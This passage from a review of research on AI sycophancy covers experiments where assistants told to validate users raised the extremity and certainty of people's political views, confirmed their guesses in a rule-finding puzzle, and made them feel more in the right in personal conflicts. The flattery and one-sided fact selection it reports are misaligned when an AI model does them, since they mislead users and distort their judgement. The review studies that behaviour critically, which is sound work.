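| Clears both sides of the same conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
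| Gives warmer feedback after "I really like" the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The similar general-knowledge scores suggest that the prompts left the model's basic ability intact. The large differences appeared when a simulated user repeatedly argued for another answer to questions about common misconceptions. Milder pressure had much smaller effects. When the user only suggested a wrong answer, the objective assistant switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 3.0% of the time and the hard-sycophantic one 9.7%. The order of the assistants also varied, and the default assistant reacted most strongly when users said they liked a piece of work.

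In the first user study, 200 people in the United States each talked with one of the assistants about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Before and after each discussion, they rated their agreement and confidence from 1 to 5. In the second study, the email task, 198 other people got at least two rounds of feedback on each of two emails.

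| Outcome | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions after which the opinion rating changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in email score (scale 0–5) | 0.337 | 0.285 | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| Average number of words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

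The share of discussions that changed someone's opinion rating did not differ detectably between the assistants (p = 0.671). This measure ignores direction, so a move from 3 to 4 counts the same as a move from 4 to 3. But compared with the default assistant, the objective one shifted people's ratings 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). It could have talked supporters out of their views or strengthened opponents' views. Since the proposals have no known right answer, neither would show that anyone's judgement had improved.

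The result for confidence is less certain. On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points, with no detectable difference between the assistants. Naveed and Fain also compared the odds that confidence fell, meaning the share of discussions with a fall divided by the share without one. After adjusting for the topic and participants' starting views, they found that these odds were 5.1 times as high for the objective assistant as for the default one (confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6). If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to falls in roughly 21 discussions with the objective assistant and 5 with the default one, so a few people answering differently would change the ratio a lot.

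That comparison remained significant after a correction for comparing several pairs of assistants (p = 0.0065). The overall test for any difference among the four assistants was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold after a correction for the number of outcomes (p = 0.056). The pattern is also odd, because confidence fell more often with the hard-sycophantic assistant than with the default or soft-sycophantic one. If agreement protected people's confidence, it should have fallen least often with the most agreeable assistant.

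Email quality improved with every assistant. After adjustment for the first draft, average final scores differed between assistants by less than 0.05 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.959). People who used the objective assistant added about 8 more words than those who used the soft-sycophantic one, but the longer emails didn't score detectably higher. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants described their written English as advanced.

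In the opinion study, participants' ratings of the assistants differed much more clearly. On five-point scales, they rated the objective assistant 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect and 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction than each of the others. They also trusted it 0.5 points less than the default assistant. The default assistant's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic assistant, even though it was nearly seven times as accurate under pressure as the hard-sycophantic one.

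These ratings match the validation benchmark better than the accuracy benchmark. The objective assistant validated users far less often than the other three, which were closer together. The match is loose, since there were only four assistants. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the objective assistant's disagreement or its manner, because its prompt also told it to be direct, keep its answers short and skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic prompts asked for warmth.

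The accuracy gap may have had little chance to affect participants. The discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges about questions of opinion, so participants had little opportunity to press a false claim until the assistant gave in. In the email study, all four assistants shared extra instructions to give feedback on clarity, grammar and tone, which may have made them more alike. With about 50 people per assistant, the studies may also have been too small to detect modest effects.

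Rating the transcripts would help to separate these explanations by showing how much the assistants differed in their actual conversations with participants. In the opinion study, Naveed and Fain did ask participants whether the assistant had encouraged them to consider other viewpoints, but their analysis covers only the ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust.

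## Measuring changes in political opinions and self-image

Naveed and Fain counted changed opinion ratings regardless of direction, so their count can't show whether an agreeable assistant makes political views more extreme or more firmly held. Researchers test for this by measuring how far each person's opinion is from the middle of the scale and how sure the person is of it.

### Extremity and certainty

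In a typical study, participants rate their support for a policy such as gun control, talk with an assistant, and then give a second rating. Attitude extremity is the distance between a rating and the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100:

extremity = |rating − 50|

Ratings of 20 and 80 therefore both have an extremity of 30. In the invented example below, four people each talk with an assistant that agrees with them.

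| Participant | Rating before | Rating after | Extremity before | Extremity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent | 20 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| Mild opponent | 40 | 35 | 10 | 15 |
| Mild supporter | 60 | 65 | 10 | 15 |
| Strong supporter | 80 | 85 | 30 | 35 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 20 | 25 |

All four moved 5 points, but the average rating stayed at 50 because the opponents moved down and the supporters moved up. Average extremity rose from 20 to 25.

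Extremity can be misleading when people change sides. Someone who moves from 60 to 30 has given up her view, yet her extremity rises from 10 to 20. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has also switched sides, but his extremity stays the same. Researchers can detect both changes by also calculating how far each person moved towards their original side, which is −30 for the first person and −10 for the second.

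Careless answers can also look like changes in opinion. On a 0-to-100 scale, a mistake on the second rating makes a person who started at exactly 50 look more extreme, and a person who started at 0 or 100 look more moderate. A comparison group solves this, because its members make the same kinds of mistakes.

The first rating also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose extremity has a standard deviation of 15 and each group has 270 people. If researchers compare only the final ratings, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is about plus or minus 2.5 points. If first and final extremity correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the first reduces that margin to about 1.1 points. However, some people remember their first answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which hides real change.

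Certainty has its own scale because someone who wants background checks on gun buyers but opposes a handgun ban might rate gun control at 55 and be completely sure of that position.

### Three experiments on four political topics

Rathje and colleagues used both measures in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The paper's three experiments had 3,285 participants in total. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and Naveed and Fain still cited that version in November 2026.

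The first experiment had 1,083 participants in the United States. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, and a fourth talked with it about dogs and cats. Of the three gun control groups, one used the default assistant, one used a sycophantic version, and one used a challenging version, which the paper calls disagreeable. The sycophantic version was told to validate and affirm the participant's perspective. The challenging version was told to question the participant's beliefs and, as Hedrih describes it, to open the participant up to other perspectives. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the chat.

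Iyer reports that the sycophantic assistant raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging assistant lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the chat about pets. Iyer doesn't say which experiment produced these figures, but he reports them alongside the result for default GPT-4o, which suggests they come from the first.

These changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rise of 2.68 would take a supporter of gun control from 80 to just under 83. If the standard deviation of extremity were 15, as in the example above, *d* would be about 0.18. The gap between the sycophantic and challenging assistants is nearly 5 points, and nearly half of it comes from the effect of the challenging assistant.

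The default assistant did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would. Iyer concludes that default GPT-4o didn't behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this experiment. That is plausible, since an assistant may affirm a user's account of a quarrel and still present both sides of a dispute over gun laws. But the result doesn't rule out a small effect, and most people use the default assistant. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a deliberately agreeable assistant can affect users' politics than of how ChatGPT was affecting them in 2025.

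The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Across the experiments, Rathje and colleagues report that sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so. On average, then, people did not harden their views when an assistant contradicted them.

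An average change in attitudes can hide people whose original views harden. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk with chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall, and people with moderate views seemed the easiest to convince. Some people with more extreme views appeared to become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. This last finding comes from reading the conversations, not from a planned statistical test, so later experiments could test it by analysing moderate and extreme participants separately.

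Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them when they could. They also rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds to take a side. People may judge bias by how far a speaker's views are from their own, which they think are about right. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats about personal conflicts, participants called the sycophantic and disapproving assistants objective about equally often. But those comments were spontaneous and few participants raised the subject, whereas Rathje and colleagues measured perceived bias in every participant.

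### Validation and one-sided facts

In a political discussion, a sycophantic assistant usually tells the user that her view is reasonable and supplies facts to support it. The third experiment separated these two behaviors by testing each kind of assistant with and without facts.

| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Validates the user and gives facts for the user's side | Only validates |
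| Challenging | Disagrees and gives facts for the other side | Only disagrees |

When the assistants gave facts, people who talked with the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked with the challenging one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the assistants gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, and that validation drove enjoyment.

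True but one-sided facts can persuade a sensible person. Suppose 20 facts bear on gun control, ten on each side, and an assistant gives a user five that all favour her side. If she thinks it picked them at random, she has good reason to become more convinced, because five random picks from an evenly divided set would all favour her side less than 2% of the time. But the assistant picked them to match her opinion, so she can't learn from them how the evidence divides. A user with the opposite view would get five facts for the other side and also become more convinced. Batista and Griffiths make the same argument about their number puzzle, where examples chosen to fit a person's guess make them more certain of it without bringing them closer to the rule.

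An assistant could get a perfect score on benchmarks that check whether it agrees with false claims and still make its users' politics more extreme through its choice of true facts. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the facts the assistant gives to supporters and opponents of the same policy.

One weakness of the conclusion about facts is that a significant difference in one pair of groups and none in another doesn't prove that the pairs differ. If the gap in extremity were 5 points with facts and 2 points without, each with a margin of error of 2.5, only the first would be significant. The difference between the two gaps would be 3 points with a margin of about 3.5, which includes zero. Researchers need to test that difference directly.

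Comparing a sycophantic assistant with a challenging one also doesn't show whether supporting facts made people's views more extreme or opposing facts made them more moderate. The first experiment suggests that both happened, since each assistant shifted people's views relative to the chat about pets.

If the conclusion holds, developers may be able to build an assistant that people enjoy and that doesn't shift their opinions. It could acknowledge the user's reasons warmly and then give the best facts on both sides. None of the four versions did this, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would still enjoy such an assistant or would see it as biased once it mentioned the other side's facts.

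### Self-image

Rathje and colleagues also had participants compare themselves with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. The same conversations with sycophantic chatbots inflated participants' belief that they were better than average.

Self-ratings have an advantage over opinions on gun control, because researchers can sometimes show that a group's self-ratings are wrong on average without knowing the truth about any one member. Suppose 1,000 people who represent the whole population each estimate what percentage of people are less intelligent than they are. The correct answers must average about 50. If the estimates average 62 before a chat and 65 after it, the group's average overestimate has grown from 12 points to 15, even if some members' high estimates are accurate.

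The argument is weaker for participants from an online panel, who may differ from the general population. It is also weaker if participants only rate themselves as above or below "average", because a few very low scores can put most people above the mean.

It is a little surprising that a short discussion of abortion or immigration can make users feel more intelligent or empathetic. A likely explanation is that the assistant praises a user's reasoning or compassion, which she may take as a judgement of her character. The effect could be brief, like the pleasure of any compliment. In the three-week study of personal advice, a sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect on self-image, but that study covered different topics and used different questions.

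### Chatbots that take a political side

Two experiments published in 2026 also compared agreeing and disagreeing chatbots on political or social questions, and neither found that agreement made people's opinions more extreme.

In the larger study, reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in the United States chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 summarised it, and participants could correct the summary before rating how much they agreed with it. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to speak as a Democrat or a Republican and to agree or disagree with them.

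The chatbot's stance had no detectable effect on how extreme participants' own views were. Each of the four groups had about 500 people, nearly twice as many as in the first gun control experiment, and the study compared agreement with disagreement, the contrast most likely to reveal an effect. Ratings may not have risen because people had just approved a summary of their own position on an issue they cared about, so many probably began close to full agreement and had little room to move up. That wouldn't explain why disagreement didn't lower their ratings, unless people are reluctant to back away from a position they have just stated.

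The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. Kim and colleagues measured affective polarisation, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. The gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. Among participants who met a chatbot from their own party, it ended 3.12 points wider if the chatbot agreed with them than if it disagreed. With a chatbot from the other party, agreement left the gap about 2.3 points narrower than disagreement did. Agreement can therefore lead to more or less hostility between parties than disagreement does, depending on which party the chatbot seems to belong to. Every group in the study had a political chat, so the results don't show whether agreement from one's own side widened the gap or disagreement narrowed it.

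The smaller experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), examined what people do after talking with a chatbot. To prepare for an online discussion of a social issue, 83 people talked with a chatbot that reinforced their views, opposed them or gave both sides. They then discussed the issue by text with another person.

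People who used the opposing chatbot were significantly more likely to change their initial opinion than those who used the other chatbots. The experiment showed no sign that the reinforcing chatbot hardened anyone's views, but with 83 people divided among three chatbots, it could easily have missed such an effect.

The participants who had heard only agreement also used more agreeable language with their human partner. Song and colleagues had wondered whether people would carry the manner of their last conversation into the next one, and this result fits that idea.

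### What a more extreme rating shows

Questions about gun control and abortion have no agreed correct answers, so a more extreme opinion isn't an error in itself. But a sycophantic assistant that moves a person from 60 to 75 would have moved her just as readily in the other direction if she had started at 40. Her new rating then depends more on her starting opinion than on the evidence, so the way she reached it is flawed even if she happens to be right.

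The size of the change depends on where people start. Someone who rates gun control at 95 has an extremity of 45, which agreement can raise by only 5 points, while a challenge could lower it by 45. If a third of participants were already at the ends of the scale, an average rise of 2.68 points would mean a rise of about 4 among everyone else. For the same reason, agreement and challenge may not be equally powerful, even though the rise with the sycophantic assistant was similar in size to the fall with the challenging one. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing topics on which many people have moderate views, or by reporting results separately for people whose views could have become more extreme.

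A coarse scale can hide small shifts. A change of 2.68 points out of 100 is about a tenth of a step on the five-point scale that Naveed and Fain used, so their failure to find a difference in how often opinions changed doesn't contradict the results for gun control.

Ratings taken minutes after a chat also can't show whether the change lasts. Kim and colleagues invited their participants back at least four weeks later for a seemingly unrelated survey, and 82% took part, with no sign that the groups dropped out at different rates. Nearly all the effects had disappeared, including a drop of almost 10 points in how far apart people thought the two parties stood on their issue. The one exception was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw more distance between themselves and their party. Those conversations had at most four exchanges. If someone discusses the news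 with an agreeable assistant every evening, a single-chat experiment can't show whether the small shifts from each conversation fade or add up.

A firmer opinion also doesn't necessarily change behaviour. A supporter of gun control who moves from 80 to 83 will probably vote the same way, though a similar shift might matter more for someone near the midpoint of the scale. When people make choices with money at stake, AI advice can even move them away from their initial leanings, as it did in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

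## Measuring confidence against a known answer

Questions about gun control and the four-day week have no agreed right answers. Researchers can't tell whether people's judgement improved or worsened when they became more certain with sycophantic chatbots, or when they became less confident, as Naveed and Fain found, with an objective assistant. A task with a right answer lets researchers check whether people are becoming surer of something true.

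### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the standard example of perfect calibration, in which people who report 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. People are overconfident if their confidence exceeds their accuracy, and underconfident if it falls short.

Suppose a group answers 60% of a quiz correctly and is 60% confident on average. After a chat with an assistant, average confidence rises to 80%. If the group now gets 80% right, the rise was justified. If it still gets 60% right, the assistant has added 20 points of false confidence. A study that recorded only confidence would report the same result in both cases.

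The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy in one number. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared gaps:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gets 7 answers out of 10 right scores 0.21 if she reports 70% confidence in each answer, and about 0.27 if she reports 95%.

Even ordinary advice can raise confidence without improving accuracy. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compares several rhetorical styles of AI advice for people judging whether claims are true. Confidence rose after every style, including those that did not improve accuracy. This is another reason to give the comparison group advice too.

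The measured effect can also depend on how beliefs are scored. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 students tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Before and after each session, they rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). When beliefs were weighted by confidence, students who used chatbots less often in daily life ended about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the less sycophantic one, and frequent users ended about 4 points lower. The number of correct beliefs did not differ detectably between the two chatbots.

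The researchers conclude that the less sycophantic chatbot improved calibration, but their score also rewards overconfidence. A student who is right about two thirds of the statements would score about 11 if she honestly rated her confidence at 33 each time, but about 33 if she always rated it at 100. Her honest ratings would earn the better Brier score.

The students' wrong beliefs moved towards the truth with the less sycophantic chatbot and did not change detectably with the sycophantic one. So the experiment is stronger evidence that sycophancy leaves mistakes uncorrected than that it makes people more confident in them. The less sycophantic chatbot had unusual help in correcting mistakes, because another model with access to the solutions gave both chatbots notes on what the student had misunderstood.

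### How true examples can create false confidence

Batista and Griffiths use probability theory to show why examples chosen to fit a person's guess make them more confident in it, even if every example is true and they reason without bias.

Suppose a woman is trying to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers and is considering two possibilities. The narrow rule allows 10 sets. The broad rule, which is the true one, allows 100, including those 10. She thinks the two rules are equally likely, tells the assistant she guesses the narrow one, and asks for another example. The assistant gives her one of the 10 sets that fit her guess.

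She assumes that the assistant picked at random from all the triples the true rule allows. If the narrow rule were true, the chance of getting this particular triple would be 1 in 10. If the broad rule were true, it would be 1 in 100. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

belief in the narrow rule = (0.5 × 1/10) ÷ (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/100) = 10/11, or about 91%

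A second example that fits her guess raises her confidence in it to 99%, and a third to 99.9%. Every example fits the true rule, and her arithmetic is correct. She is wrong only about how the assistant chose the examples.

An assistant that ignored her guess would pick from all 100 triples. Each triple would have a 9 in 10 chance of refuting the narrow rule, so the rule would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving three examples.

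Batista and Griffiths also prove that tailored examples leave a group's average belief unchanged. They assume that people guess each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, so among 2,000 people like this woman, half guess the narrow rule and half the broad one. Each person then gets one example that fits their guess.

| Guess | Example | People | Belief in the narrow rule afterwards |
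|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | Fits both rules | 1,000 | 91% |
| Broad rule | Fits both rules | 100 | 91% |
| Broad rule | Fits only the broad rule | 900 | 0% |
| Everyone | | 2,000 | 50% on average |

Everyone is now at least 91% sure of one rule or the other, but average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%. If the assistant had ignored the guesses, about 200 people would have ended at 91% and 1,800 at 0%, for an average of 9%. The tailored examples bring the group no closer to the truth because the assistant based them only on the guesses, which contain no new information about the rule. Over many rounds, about half the group would become almost certain of the narrow rule and the other half almost certain of the broad one.

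The assumption about guesses makes this result fairly optimistic. If all 2,000 people named the narrow rule because it came to mind first, they would all end at 91%, and the group as a whole would move away from the truth.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason's participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and asked whether other triples obeyed a hidden rule. Most proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The rule was "increasing numbers", but someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, hear that it was allowed, and feel surer.

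In the new version, the assistant supplied the triples, and the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. The researchers randomly assigned 557 people to five versions of GPT-5.1. Everyone saw 2-4-6 and then two more triples. After each triple, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The table shows how many people had identified the rule by the end, and how much the average rating changed between the first guess and the last.

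| Assistant | How it chose the triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Confirming | To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
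| Default | Its own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Batista and Griffiths plot the agreeable group's change in confidence but don't give the number. The random and default groups differed by 23.6 percentage points in how often they found the rule (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0), and by almost two standard deviations in how their confidence changed (*d* = 1.92). These are very large differences for a task that took about five minutes.

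The default group was badly overconfident by the end, even though its confidence rose by only 5.4 points. The random group's confidence fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at 57 or higher. All the groups made their first guess after seeing the same 2-4-6 sequence, so the default group probably started about as high and ended above 60, but only 6% of its members had found the rule. The random group ended at 43 or lower with 29.5% correct, so its confidence was much closer to its accuracy, though more of its members had left before the final rating.

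The researchers also looked at just the people who never found the rule, so any confidence they had was misplaced. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 points in the disconfirming group (*d* = 1.02). This is the most direct evidence for the argument, because both groups were wrong but only the people who had seen examples that fit their guess became more confident.

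### Agreement, flattery and instructions

The evidence that confirming examples stop people from finding the truth is weaker. Batista and Griffiths predicted that the confirming group would find the rule less often than the disconfirming group, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not significant (confidence interval −2.9 to 14.5). The default group did significantly worse than the disconfirming group (p = 0.043), but only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Only about six people in the default group found the rule, and an AI model classified the guesses as correct or incorrect, so a few misclassifications could change that result.

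One likely reason contradiction helped so little is that the real puzzle has many possible rules, whereas the worked example has two. If a participant guesses "numbers that go up by two", the disconfirming assistant might show 2-8-14. This would rule out her guess, but the numbers still rise in equal steps, so she may switch to another wrong rule. A random triple such as 84-12-30 would rule out both rising order and equal steps. People in the disconfirming group saw only two new triples, so they had little chance to work through the remaining possibilities. An assistant that always disagrees may therefore make people doubt a wrong belief without helping them find the right one.

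Flattery doesn't explain the results either. The agreeable assistant praised people's thinking, yet 11.8% of its users found the rule, compared with 5.9% of the default assistant's users. With about 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that praise made people less likely to find the rule. This fits Rathje and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided facts, not praise, made people's political views more extreme.

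Batista and Griffiths conclude that a default chatbot affects people in much the same way as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The two groups' confidence was statistically equivalent within a margin of 11.3 points. For finding the rule, the margin was 11.9 percentage points, about twice the default group's success rate, so a group in which nearly three times as many people found the rule could have counted as equivalent. The conclusion also rests on participants' results. Counting how many of the default chatbot's triples fitted the participant's latest guess would be a more direct test.

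The assistant may not have picked its examples to please the user. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to check it, and respond with a supporting example. They also suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to agree, and that models tend to produce text consistent with what the user has already written. The reason makes no difference to the user, because the argument depends only on how the assistant picks examples. But it affects how far the result applies. If the model treated the guess as an instruction, a clearer request to test it might solve the problem, and the experiment would show less about conversations in which nobody proposes a rule.

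### Beyond the number puzzle

People have little reason to think hard about a five-minute puzzle that pays a flat $1.10, and few people have strong feelings about even numbers. Two other studies suggest that similar processes occur with more familiar questions.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied what happens when people word searches to match their existing beliefs. In one study, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and wrote a search query. They tended to search for benefits if they thought it was healthy and for risks if they thought it was harmful (correlation 0.34). Only 8% said they had wanted to confirm their belief. This fits Batista and Griffiths' claim that people can end up with one-sided evidence without looking for reassurance.

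Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". After reading the Google results, the two groups disagreed about nuclear energy by 1.39 standard deviations. With ChatGPT, the gap was 0.50, even though each answer also acknowledged the other side. There was no known right answer to compare these beliefs against. But since the assignment was random, people's beliefs depended on the wording of a query, which has nothing to do with whether nuclear energy is good.

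*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested 60 people with little chatbot experience on a task with expert answers. They ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with GPT-4o, which had no instruction to agree. People's first lists contained an average of 2.2 items that were not in the experts' top six. The more of these a person listed, the more such items the assistant recommended, and final rankings were less accurate when the assistant repeated more of the person's errors.

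This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because people who start with worse lists may also write vaguer messages or be worse at using good advice. Koyuturk and colleagues also note that language models tend to reuse what is already in a conversation, so some of the repetition may not be caused by agreeableness.

### Users who discount the assistant's agreement

The woman with the two rules becomes falsely confident because she thinks the assistant picks its examples at random. If she knew that it always picked triples to fit her guess, she would expect a fitting triple whichever rule was true, so seeing one would leave her belief at 50%. She would avoid the false confidence, but she still wouldn't learn the rule.

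Partial suspicion protects her less, and how much it protects her depends on what she suspects. The table shows how strongly she believes the narrow rule after seeing examples that all fit her guess.

| What she thinks about the assistant | After 1 example | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always picks at random | 91% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| There is a 50% chance that it always picks to fit her guess | 65% | 66% | 67% |
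| It picks to fit her guess half the time | 65% | 77% | Almost 100% |
| It always picks to fit her guess | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If she thinks the assistant may be sycophantic throughout, each example that fits the narrow rule also strengthens that suspicion, so her belief in the rule stops rising at two thirds. If she is sure that half of the examples are honest, she discounts each one but still treats it as weak evidence, and ten of them make her almost certain of the rule. In the simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), suspicious users also reached false certainty less often than trusting ones, but some still did.

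People often fail to discount evidence even when they know exactly how it was selected. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, but left out some or all of those on the other side. Participants had to answer questions about this procedure correctly before they could start.

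Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each, so averaging all six gives the best estimate, 110. Many participants gave answers like 130. Among those who followed a consistent method, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. An average effect of sycophancy could therefore hide two different groups, one that isn't misled at all and one that takes every example at face value.

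Enke found that a reminder to think about the missing numbers cut this neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction but didn't think of it. More complicated versions of the task increased the neglect. The correction is harder still in conversations with an assistant, because users rarely know that it has selected anything. Only 7 of the 24 students in *Invisible Saboteurs* described a difference between the two chatbots related to sycophancy.

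Telling people about sycophancy also doesn't guarantee that they will discount it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it and how objective they thought it was. The banner had no detectable effect on how much they felt in the right (*d* = −0.08, confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03). The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and the interval includes slightly larger reductions, so the banner may still have had an effect large enough to matter. Because the conflicts had no known answers, the experiment can't show how much people should have discounted the assistant's agreement.

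Koyuturk and colleagues could check participants' rankings against expert answers. Halfway through, they showed everyone a video about sycophancy and taught one group to leave their own assumptions out of their messages and ask for criticism. Afterwards, the assistant was less likely to rank that group's wrong items where the group had ranked them, but it repeated just as many of those items. The group's final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's.

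Showing people broader evidence seems to work better than asking them to correct for narrow evidence. Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to account for how narrow their searches were had limited success, but people changed their beliefs more when a search engine or chatbot gave them broader results than they had asked for.

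## Measuring judgements about personal conflicts

Many people ask chatbots about their personal conflicts. In a survey of single Americans that Cheng and colleagues cite, nearly half of those under 30 had used AI for relationship advice. The three experiments in their *Science* paper, with 2,405 participants in total, are the main evidence on how a sycophantic answer affects people's judgement of a conflict. In experiments 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In experiment 3, participants discussed a conflict of their own with a live AI assistant.

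### Other people's conflicts

Each of the 804 participants in experiment 2a read one of four stories adapted from Reddit. In one, the narrator announces a pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, three weeks after the narrator's sister-in-law had a miscarriage. In another, a 15-year-old girl tells her mother at a birthday dinner that it was her aunt who raised her. Participants then read an AI model's reply, which said the narrator was either in the right or in the wrong. They wrote how they might feel and act, composed a message to the other person in the story, and answered the rating questions as if they were the narrator.

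On the 7-point scale, people who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves about two points more in the right than people who read the disapproving reply, and more than a point less willing to repair the relationship. The table gives these differences for all three experiments, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for 2a and 3. Experiment 2b was about as large as 2a, so its margins of error should be similar, roughly 0.3 points either way.

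| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: vignettes, varying the tone | 804 | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 2b: vignettes, varying the stated source | 801 | 1.55 | −1.04 |
| 3: live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The figures for 2a are for replies in a plain, machine-like tone, and come from a statistical model that estimates the effect separately for each tone. For replies in the tone of a close friend, the same model gives differences of 2.00 and −1.55. Warmth therefore can't explain the main result, because the plain replies had nearly the full effect. Cheng and colleagues also say that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to work as a remedy, but the data support this less clearly. The interval for how much the friendly tone changed the effect on willingness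 to repair runs from −0.65 to 0.22, so friendliness could have increased the effect by half.

News reports mostly gave these results as percentages. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, for example, reports that willingness to apologise or help resolve the conflict dropped by 10 to 28%. The 28% is a drop in the average rating, not in the number of people who were willing. Averaged over both tones, the rating in experiment 2a was 1.45 points lower than the disapproving group's average of about 5.2, and 1.45 ÷ 5.2 is 28%. If the researchers had numbered the same seven answers from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the drop would have been 35%, but the difference would still have been 1.45 points.

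In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

The instructions in experiment 2a asked people to explain in the message "why you are in the right or in the wrong". Someone who had just accepted that she was in the right could not apologise without ignoring the instructions. The messages therefore partly measure the same judgement as the question about who was right. Asking people to write what they would actually send would have been a better test of whether they would try to repair the relationship, because people often apologise to keep the peace even when they think they did nothing wrong.

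### Knowing that the reply came from an AI

In experiment 2b, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. To test whether knowing about the AI protected people, they checked whether the gap between the sycophantic and disapproving groups was smaller among those who thought an AI wrote the reply. They found no such protection, even though people rated the reply as less trustworthy when they thought it came from an AI.

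The experiment is better at ruling out strong protection than weak protection. If its groups were the same size as those in 2a, it could have missed a reduction of nearly half a point in an effect of 1.55.

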